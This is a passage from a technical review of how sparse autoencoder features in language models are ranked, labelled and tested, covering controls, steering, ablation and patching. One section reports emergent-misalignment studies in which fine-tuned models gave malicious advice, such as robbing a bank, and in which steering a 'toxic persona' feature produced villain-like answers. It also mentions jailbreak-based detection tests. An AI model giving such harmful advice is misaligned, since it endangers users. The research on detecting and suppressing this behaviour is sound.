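All three reconstruct the activation exactly, because the extra parts in B and C cancel. The features in B and C have a similarity of only 0.36, so they don't match. If we ablate the first feature in B, the reconstruction becomes (5, −6.67, 0). The second entry was zero in the real activation, so the ablation has introduced a large error. The model's predictions get much worse, which makes the feature look important, but the damage comes mostly from breaking a cancellation inside the dictionary. Delisle and Tan found that in four of the models, the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction was enough to cause 88 to 100% of the average damage.

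The next table gives the percentage of features shared between runs. The last column leaves out features that point noticeably along the dominant direction, which make up 0.7% to 4% of the features in use.

| Model | Variation along one direction | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 |
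| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 |

When importance is measured by ablation, the two Gemma models appear to be an exception, since their most important features recur more often than the rest. With a gradient-based score, however, the top 50 were shared at rates of only 45.5% and 16.0%, both below the figure for the whole dictionary. The ablation result therefore does not apply to Gemma features ranked by gradients.

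The type of ablation also matters. A feature's strength, wherever it fires, can be replaced with another of its typical strengths instead of zero. This change raised the shared portion of the top 50 features to 83% in GPT-2, but only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

These results do not transfer directly to attribution graphs, because Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by their effect on general text, while a graph ranks transcoder features by their effect on one answer. Training method also matters. In dictionaries trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the top features recurred at least 95% of the time. A researcher with a ready-made dictionary can still find the dominant direction and check whether the top features lie along it. If a second dictionary exists for the same layer, checking whether the features recur there is a more direct test. Recurrence alone does not establish a meaning, since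 a feature for the word "the" may recur in every run.

### Names chosen after the ranking

The labels on feature pages were written before the search, which gives them an advantage over names that a researcher makes up. The model that labelled a feature "Texas" was not given the Dallas prompt, so it could not have fitted the label to the answer.

But it covers only part of the naming. The researcher still decides which of several labels to quote, which features to put in the diagram and what to call each group. The prompt also influences the labels before the researcher makes these choices, as a thought experiment shows.

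*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known attribution graph, for the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Someone could build a similar graph for Gemma 2 2B from features picked at random among all those active on the prompt. About 1,850 features would be active on the token "Dallas" across the layers. Many would have labels about Texas, American cities, sports teams or place names, because such features fire on "Dallas". On the last token, many would promote the names of places. A reader who knows that the answer is Austin could arrange a few of these features into a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, even though no search had selected them.

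Suppose 20% of the features active on "Dallas" have a label that a generous reader would accept as "Texas". A random sample of ten of these features would have a 62% chance of containing at least two such labels and a 0.6% chance of containing at least six. Two Texas labels among the ten features with the highest attributions would therefore be unremarkable, while six would be good evidence that the ranking favours Texas features.

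Comparing the graph with the whole dictionary would wrongly make two Texas labels look impressive, because most features in the dictionary are inactive on the prompt and could never have appeared in the graph. For example, if one in 1,000 features in the dictionary had a Texas label, the chance of finding two or more among ten random features would be about 1 in 22,000.

By the same figures, a fitting label is weak evidence about what a single feature does. Suppose ten of the 1,850 features carry out the step from Dallas to Texas, and nine of these have a Texas label. About 368 of the other features have one too, so only about 2% of the features with a Texas label carry out that step. Most of the evidence has to come from the attribution and from experiments on the model.

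Active features chosen at random still carry meaning. If a reliable Texas feature fires on "Dallas", the model probably represents Texas at that point, but it may not use this information to reach the answer.

A researcher can measure the 20% directly instead of guessing it. They can mix the top-ranked features with random ones that are active on the same tokens and layers, remove the attributions, and ask someone who doesn't know which are which to mark the labels that fit. This takes little work and shows how readily people accept a label as fitting.

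### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some where the signal was significantly related to the emotions in the pictures.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that work on neural networks has the same weakness. It demonstrates this with a version of BERT that has random numbers in place of its learned parameters. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the analysis searched each layer for directions that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the usual 5% level, although the network had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the same activations also predicted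 the sentiment with some success.

False correlations are easier to deal with, because a correction for multiple tests removes them. It is harder to recognise a result that is clearly better than chance but no better than a random network would give, such as the good label scores that Heap and colleagues found for untrained models. Recognising such a result requires a comparison with a random network.

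The paper therefore proposes that researchers test each finding against an explicit alternative account of where it came from. It lists several that are cheap to build:

- the same architecture with random parameters, which shows what the structure of the network and the text can produce without learning
- the same model with only one block reset, which shows whether the finding depends on what that block learned
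- a random rotation of the activations, which keeps the distances between them but breaks their alignment with particular directions
- shuffled labels for the texts, which show how good the best result looks when there is nothing to find
- a partly trained version of the model, which shows whether the finding was already there before the model could do the task

The researcher runs the same analysis on B versions of the alternative and counts how many give a result at least as strong as the real one. If none do, the p-value is 1/(B + 1). Twenty versions are enough to get below 5%, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

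A control for a circuit lookup has to repeat the whole analysis, including reading the feature pages. If a researcher shuffles the prompts, repeats the search and finds that the top features still suggest a plausible explanation, that explanation comes from the reader and the labels.

Such tests do not address one of the paper's main concerns, that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence. A network can have two pathways that are each sufficient for the answer, as Gemma may have for Dallas and Austin, and ablating either one may then change nothing. The researcher needs an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, since a stricter significance level would not help to decide between them.

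*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is a position paper and doesn't estimate how many published readings of features are wrong. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. A researcher who looks up the top 20 features to get ideas doesn't need a p-value until they present one of those ideas as a finding.

### Knockoffs

A different approach limits the share of false discoveries in the whole list instead of testing one finding at a time. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) adapts a statistical method called knockoffs to SAE features. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same relations to the other features but no connection of its own with the outcome. The method works like this:

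1. Create a knockoff for every feature.
2. Train one classifier to predict the outcome from the features and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature j, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the feature's weight: Wⱼ = |weight of feature| − |weight of knockoff|.
4. Select the features whose W is at least t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies the rule below.

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

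An irrelevant feature is no more useful to the classifier than its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have strongly positive ones. The limit q is the highest false discovery rate, meaning the average share of discoveries that are false, that the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, with q = 0.1 and whether a sentence was positive or negative as the outcome. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features reached it. Under the rule, at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or below, since 11 gives a ratio of 12/129 (0.093) and 12 would give 13/129 (just over 0.1).

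The guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed, which Enkhbayar approximates with a normal distribution. SAE features fit that poorly because they are never negative and are usually zero. One of the selected features fires on only 5% of inputs, whereas a normally distributed copy would almost never be exactly zero. The 10% is therefore better understood as a target than as a proven limit. Enkhbayar acknowledges the approximation in the abstract but claims elsewhere in the paper to make no assumption of normality.

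Even if the guarantee held perfectly, the result would not fully support some of Enkhbayar's conclusions. The 10% is an average over many uses of the method, so more than 13 of these 129 features could be false. The 383 rejected features aren't necessarily noise, since a real but weak connection can fail to reach the threshold. Irrelevant features should also have negative values about half the time under this method, which weakens the case for Enkhbayar's description of the features with the most negative values as misleading.

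Before the test, Enkhbayar also narrowed the dictionary from 32,768 features to the 512 with the highest average activation, because the method needs more texts than features. This favours features that fire often, and seven of the ten with the highest W fire on more than half of the inputs. The test left out most rare features with specific meanings, which are often the ones a reader would want to look up.

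Knockoffs can support a claim that a feature carries information about the outcome that the other tested features don't. As Enkhbayar says, the method doesn't show what the feature represents or whether the model uses it.

### Fresh prompts and random features

Held-out prompts and random-feature controls are simpler than knockoffs for someone with a short list of features from a circuit. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses both. It divides 1,200 texts into 60% for training the dictionary, 20% for selecting features and 20% for testing them. Between 605 and 1,453 features per dictionary passed the selection threshold, and the paper tested the top 150. It does not present their high selection scores as a finding, because the procedure guaranteed them.

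Each selected feature is then compared with three random features that have a similar firing rate and average activation. An earlier version used one control, matched only on firing rate. Matching on average activation is important because removing a feature with large activations changes the model more, whatever the feature represents.

The control features for a circuit should come from the same layers as the selected features, as Birardi and Paulo's random sets did. They should also be active on the same prompt, and preferably on the same token. A random feature from the whole dictionary would usually be inactive, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so almost any selected feature would have a larger effect.

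The fresh prompts should change the wording as well as the facts. For a feature labelled "say a capital city" in the Dallas graph, replacing Dallas with Oakland is a useful start, but the sentence still contains the word "capital". A better set would include "The seat of government of the state containing Dallas is", where the feature should still promote Austin or other capitals, and "Dallas has attracted a lot of foreign capital", where it should stay inactive. The researcher should write down these predictions before running the model, and test the random features on the same prompts.

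## Testing whether a feature does what its label says

The prompts about foreign capital and the seat of government test when the "say a capital city" feature fires and whether it then promotes capitals. The feature's place in the Dallas graph also implies that the model uses it to get from Texas to Austin. Each of these claims needs its own test, because a feature can pass one and fail another.

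| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fires on X | Run the model on new texts about X and on near misses | The feature misses X or fires on the near misses |
| The feature makes the model write about X | Steer with the feature on unrelated prompts | The output doesn't turn to X, or random features have the same effect |
| The feature carries X to a later step | Ablate the feature, or give it the strength it has on another prompt | The answer doesn't change as predicted, or it changes just as much where the step is unnecessary |

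### Near misses

A near miss is a text that shares words or a topic with the label but lacks the property the label describes. For a label about bridges, a near miss could be a text about a dental bridge. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) produced such texts in bulk for *AxBench*. For each concept, a language model listed related words with several meanings, picked a meaning for each one that the feature should ignore, and wrote texts using the word in that sense.

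Wu and colleagues took 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. They measured how well the feature with each label separated texts containing the concept from ordinary texts and near misses. The average AUROC was only 0.695. The same dictionary usually contained a better detector. When they used labelled examples to find the feature that best separated the texts, the average rose to 0.917.

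However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on the same texts, so even a score of 0.917 doesn't show that a feature responds to meaning rather than vocabulary. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the poor result to Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

A researcher checking one feature can write near misses by hand, but needs more than a handful. If the feature stays inactive on all 20 near misses in a test, it could still fire on up to 14% of similar texts (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 near misses, all inactive. The researcher should also decide beforehand how strong an activation must be to count, since many features fire weakly on loosely related text.

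### Features that respond and features that produce

A feature that responds to a concept often fails to produce that concept in the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens the feature most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20.

To get the output score, they steer strongly with the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the listed token that now ranks highest. They calculate P with and without steering:

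P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of the token

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is close to 1, so the score is roughly the token's probability under steering.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. Most features scored high on either the input score or the output score and almost zero on the other. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to show the opposite pattern, and in the layers between, both scores were low.

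One layer-8 feature fires on "primary" and promotes forms of that word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a", but very strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature that promotes forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with it produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

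"Primary" is a reasonable label for the layer-8 feature, but the feature doesn't make the model write "primary". Even the few features with high scores on both measures can have effects that their associated words don't predict. Steering with a feature whose top promoted token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

The input score counts only tokens that the feature both fires on and promotes. A late feature that fires on "her" and promotes "hair" would score zero even if its inputs followed a clear pattern, so a low input score doesn't show that a feature's inputs are unreadable.

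### Scoring a label by its effect

Someone reading steered text can easily find what they expect to find. Paulo and colleagues use an intervention score that replaces the reader with a language model:

score = average log p(label | steered text) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

Here p is the probability that the scoring model assigns to the label given the text. If the average rises from −12 to −9, the score is 3, so steering made the label about 20 times (e³) more likely.

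Very strong steering can earn a high score for an uninteresting reason. If the model repeats one word, a label naming that word is easy to guess. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal steering strength, which they measure by how far steering moves the model's predictions:

strength = average of Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over every possible next token t, where p(t) is the token's ordinary probability and q(t) is its probability under steering. The result is zero if steering changes none of these probabilities.

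The intervention score was tested on a layer-32 dictionary for Gemma 2 9B with two controls: features from an untrained SAE, and real features with randomly assigned labels. Real features with their own labels scored higher than both controls. Intervention scores correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, so features whose inputs were harder to describe tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe.

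That comparison used two labels per feature, one written from its inputs and one from its effects. To test whether an existing input label also describes the feature's output, a researcher would have to put that same label into the formula.

### Labelled features against simpler steering methods

*AxBench* also tested whether features could make a model write about the concept in their label. Wu and colleagues steered the model while it answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall.

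Wu and colleagues compared SAE features with prompting and with several methods that learn from labelled examples. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. A linear probe is a classifier that learns one direction separating the two sets. ReFT-r1, which they introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering. Prompting asks the model to detect the concept in a text or include it in its output. The table gives averages over the four layers.

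| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing features that detected the concept better did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features. The gap between detecting a concept and producing it therefore also exists outside feature dictionaries.

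Arad and colleagues replied that *AxBench* had steered with the wrong features. They repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
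| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a gain of two to three times over the original *AxBench* figures, but compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered scores also exclude every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. The filtered scores therefore measure how well the dictionary steers when it has a suitable feature, but not how often it has one.

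In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also changed the labels. They matched Gemma 2 9B features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched a tag if the share of a post's tokens on which it fired predicted well whether the post had that tag. After removing features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. Their method chooses the concepts that the dictionary handles best, so it is an easier test than starting from a fixed list.

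Better features may also appear further down a ranking. *AxBench* and its critics test one feature at a time, but a dictionary can split a concept over several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal for steering. Features whose directions were close to that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, which suggests including such neighbours.

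These results suggest that a label written from example texts is a poor guide to what a feature will do when steered, and that checking the feature's output directly is a much better one. Prompting is still a better way to control the model than steering, but this matters less to someone who steers only to test a label.

### Testing a role in a circuit

Researchers can test a claim about a feature's role by checking its effects on other features as well as on the model's answer. If "Texas" features lead the model to answer "Austin" by activating "say Austin" features, then ablating the "Texas" features should weaken the "say Austin" features and lower the logit of "Austin".

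The researcher can then repeat the ablation while holding the "say Austin" features at their original strengths. If the logit falls by 3 in the first test and by only 1 in the second, about two thirds of the effect passes through the "say Austin" features. If it falls by 3 both times, the "Texas" features affect the answer through some other route, and the arrow in the diagram is wrong.

The predictions should also cover prompts whose answers should not change, because an ablation that damages every answer equally does not support the feature's label. Ablating a "say a capital" feature should affect questions about the capitals of other states but leave the answer to "Dallas is in the state of" largely unchanged. Ablating a "Texas" feature should affect both that answer and the answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

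Patching is often more informative than ablation. Here, it means giving a feature on the Dallas prompt the strength it has on the Oakland prompt. This tests whether the feature carries the fact that differs between the prompts, and it avoids setting the feature to a value it might never have in normal use.

As with the fresh prompts, the researcher should write down these predictions beforehand, including how large a change would count.

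### Removing features that people judged irrelevant

In their sparse feature circuits study, Marks and colleagues ran one of the clearest practical tests of human judgements about features. They used a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier.

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. They used only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could do perfectly in training by detecting gender. They then tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

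They then found the circuit behind the classifier's answers, which contained 67 features. For each feature, they read its top activating texts from the Pile and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. A public feature page gives much the same information, although they used their own interface. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and ablated all 55.

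The table gives accuracies in percent on the balanced set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so the ideal is 50. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing the 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
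| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Concept bottleneck probing, an existing method, gives a classifier only scores for how closely a text matches each concept in a named list. For the two rows below it, Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the features or neurons with the largest effect on gender accuracy. The people who read the features did not have the balanced set's labels, yet their choices gave the same profession accuracy and did better on the worst group. Marks and colleagues also tried applying SHIFT to neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

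The classifier was retrained on the original biased biographies, in which gender predicted profession perfectly. It still relied on gender slightly less than before, apparently because the gender features had been removed and it had to learn from the remaining features.

This is good evidence that people can tell from example texts and output effects whether a feature has to do with gender. It is weaker evidence for any single label, because the 55 features were ablated together and a few wrong judgements might not have shown. A useful extra control would be to ablate a random 55 of the 67 features, which would remove, on average, about ten of the 12 features that people wanted to keep.

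### The misaligned-persona study

SHIFT began with a circuit, but researchers can also start from a change in a model's behaviour. A model fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) to write insecure code may also start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

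To find out what had changed, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features for the middle layer of GPT-4o:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and calculated how much each feature's average activation had increased.
2. They ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and took 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the original model with each candidate at a fixed strength. For the most promising ones, they then adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
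4. They kept the ten features that most strongly produced misaligned answers, and only then worked out what the features meant.

The labels therefore played no part in choosing the ten. The researchers wrote them by reading top activating texts, using automated labelling and looking at promoted tokens. The strongest feature, which they called "toxic persona", ranked tenth in the original list. It fired on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain.

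Adding this feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The second result matters because a feature that merely damaged the model might produce bad answers when added, but subtracting it would be unlikely to restore good ones. The change in the feature's activation also separated every aligned model in the comparison from every misaligned one. The activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the misalignment tests detected a problem.

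Steering also revealed differences between features with similar labels. Steering with the "toxic persona" feature led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a "sarcasm/satire" feature caused factual errors. But the final ten also included features labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", which have no obvious connection with harmful advice. Their labels may be incomplete, or the model may have learned from fiction to speak as someone other than a helpful assistant. The steering results don't show which explanation is correct.

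Ranking features by how much their activations increased also missed part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the 1,000 features whose activations had fallen the most. Steering some of these back up re-aligned the misaligned models.

### Follow-ups on open models

Another team partly repeated the study on the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. They took the 200 features, out of 131,072, whose directions best matched the change in average activation, and used automated labels, steering and their own reading to pick ten for each model. One Llama feature fired on jailbreaks in which the user asks for an evil character, and steering with it produced plans for mass destruction.

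Ablating the ten features at a single layer substantially reduced misaligned answers without making the models incoherent, but some misalignment remained. Many of the features had also become stronger, though by less, in a comparison model fine-tuned on good medical advice. An increase after fine-tuning is therefore not in itself a sign of misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the work to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with single features raised misalignment rates to as high as 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which fits the labels.

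*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that such interventions need a random control of the same size. It treats the persona as a small set of directions, extracted before any misaligned model exists. Directions in a crowded activation space overlap, so changing any set of that size could affect misalignment a little. The paper therefore compares adding and removing the persona directions with doing the same to a matched random set.

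### Comparison with simpler tools

The persona studies show that features can help explain a change in behaviour, but not that a dictionary was necessary. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether one was necessary for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They reasoned that if features matched the model's real concepts, a detector built on a few of them should work well on new kinds of prompt.

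In the test set, some harmful requests came with jailbreak text that was not in the detectors' training data. Some harmless requests contained harmful-looking text but asked the model only to list synonyms or put the text in capitals. A linear probe on the full activations was almost perfect, even on these new prompts. A detector based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

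A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activation, so the dictionary had discarded some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case a probe could combine many concepts while each feature correctly represented one. They still decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

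Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* after testing SAE-based detectors in several settings. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong simpler method. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

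Defenders reply that dictionaries are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. A linear probe can find a direction for harmful intent only if someone has thought of harmful intent and collected examples. Wang and colleagues found sarcasm features in the ranking, so they did not have to guess that sarcasm might be involved in bad medical advice. They say SAEs immediately gave them hypotheses to test and helped them make more progress, more quickly, than simpler methods did.

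Smith and colleagues partly agree. They still expect SAEs to help with puzzling failures, and their SAE detectors exposed a flaw in the data, where harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting details such as final brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such flaws with simpler methods. Wang and colleagues concede that their case was relatively easy, since they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it reliably and were comparing models before and after short fine-tuning.

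If dictionaries are for suggesting hypotheses, their labels don't have to be right every time, because a wrong label just leads to a failed experiment. This argument holds only if someone runs the experiment, so it doesn't justify trusting a circuit diagram whose labels were taken from a database without testing.

### How causal tests mislead

Steering and ablation change the model they are used to test, so they can produce effects that have little to do with how it normally works.

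**Strong steering degrades the text.** In *AxBench*, the model followed instructions less well as steering got stronger, whichever method was used. In early layers, the concept also faded from the text beyond a certain strength. With too much steering, Arad and colleagues' "hair" feature produced only the word "hair", which would score highly on a test that only counted hair-related words. They therefore discarded strengths that produced too many such words, and chose among the rest by dividing the count by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model.

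It helps to report the effect at several strengths, starting with those shown on the feature's page. An effect that appears only at much higher strengths is weak evidence about how the model normally works, as with the swap between Dallas and Oakland.

**Backup components can hide the effect of an ablation.** When an earlier part of the model is removed, a later part may compensate. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the logit of "Austin", and ablating it causes another component to add 2.5 more than usual. The logit falls by only 0.5, so the feature looks unimportant. Holding the later components at their original values reveals the full effect of 3. Researchers can also ablate the suspected backups at the same time.

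Marks and colleagues tested whether the rest of the model could compensate when they removed features from their subject-verb agreement circuits. Removing a few features eliminated the model's ability to do the task, so no backup took over. Getting the same effect by removing neurons required removing hundreds of them.

**Patching can activate a dormant pathway.** In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that patching a direction can change the answer exactly as predicted even when the model doesn't use that direction. An activation with three entries is enough to see how. For an input x, suppose the activation and the output are:

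activation = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × second entry + third entry

The first entry tracks x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The model really uses the third. Now take the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two entries, and patch it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

| Run | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
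| x = 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| x = 1, with the direction patched from x = 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch changes the output from 1 to 5 because the difference in the first entry also changes the second, which is never active in an ordinary run. This makes the direction falsely appear to carry x to the output. Ablating the direction is just as misleading, since it turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1) and changes the output to 0.

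Patching the entries one at a time reveals the mistake. Replacing the first or second entry alone leaves the output at 1, and replacing the third changes it to 5. In a real model, the part of a direction that can affect later layers and the part that can't rarely line up with single entries, so a researcher has to separate the two parts. If the part that can affect later layers barely varies between ordinary prompts, the patch has probably activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.
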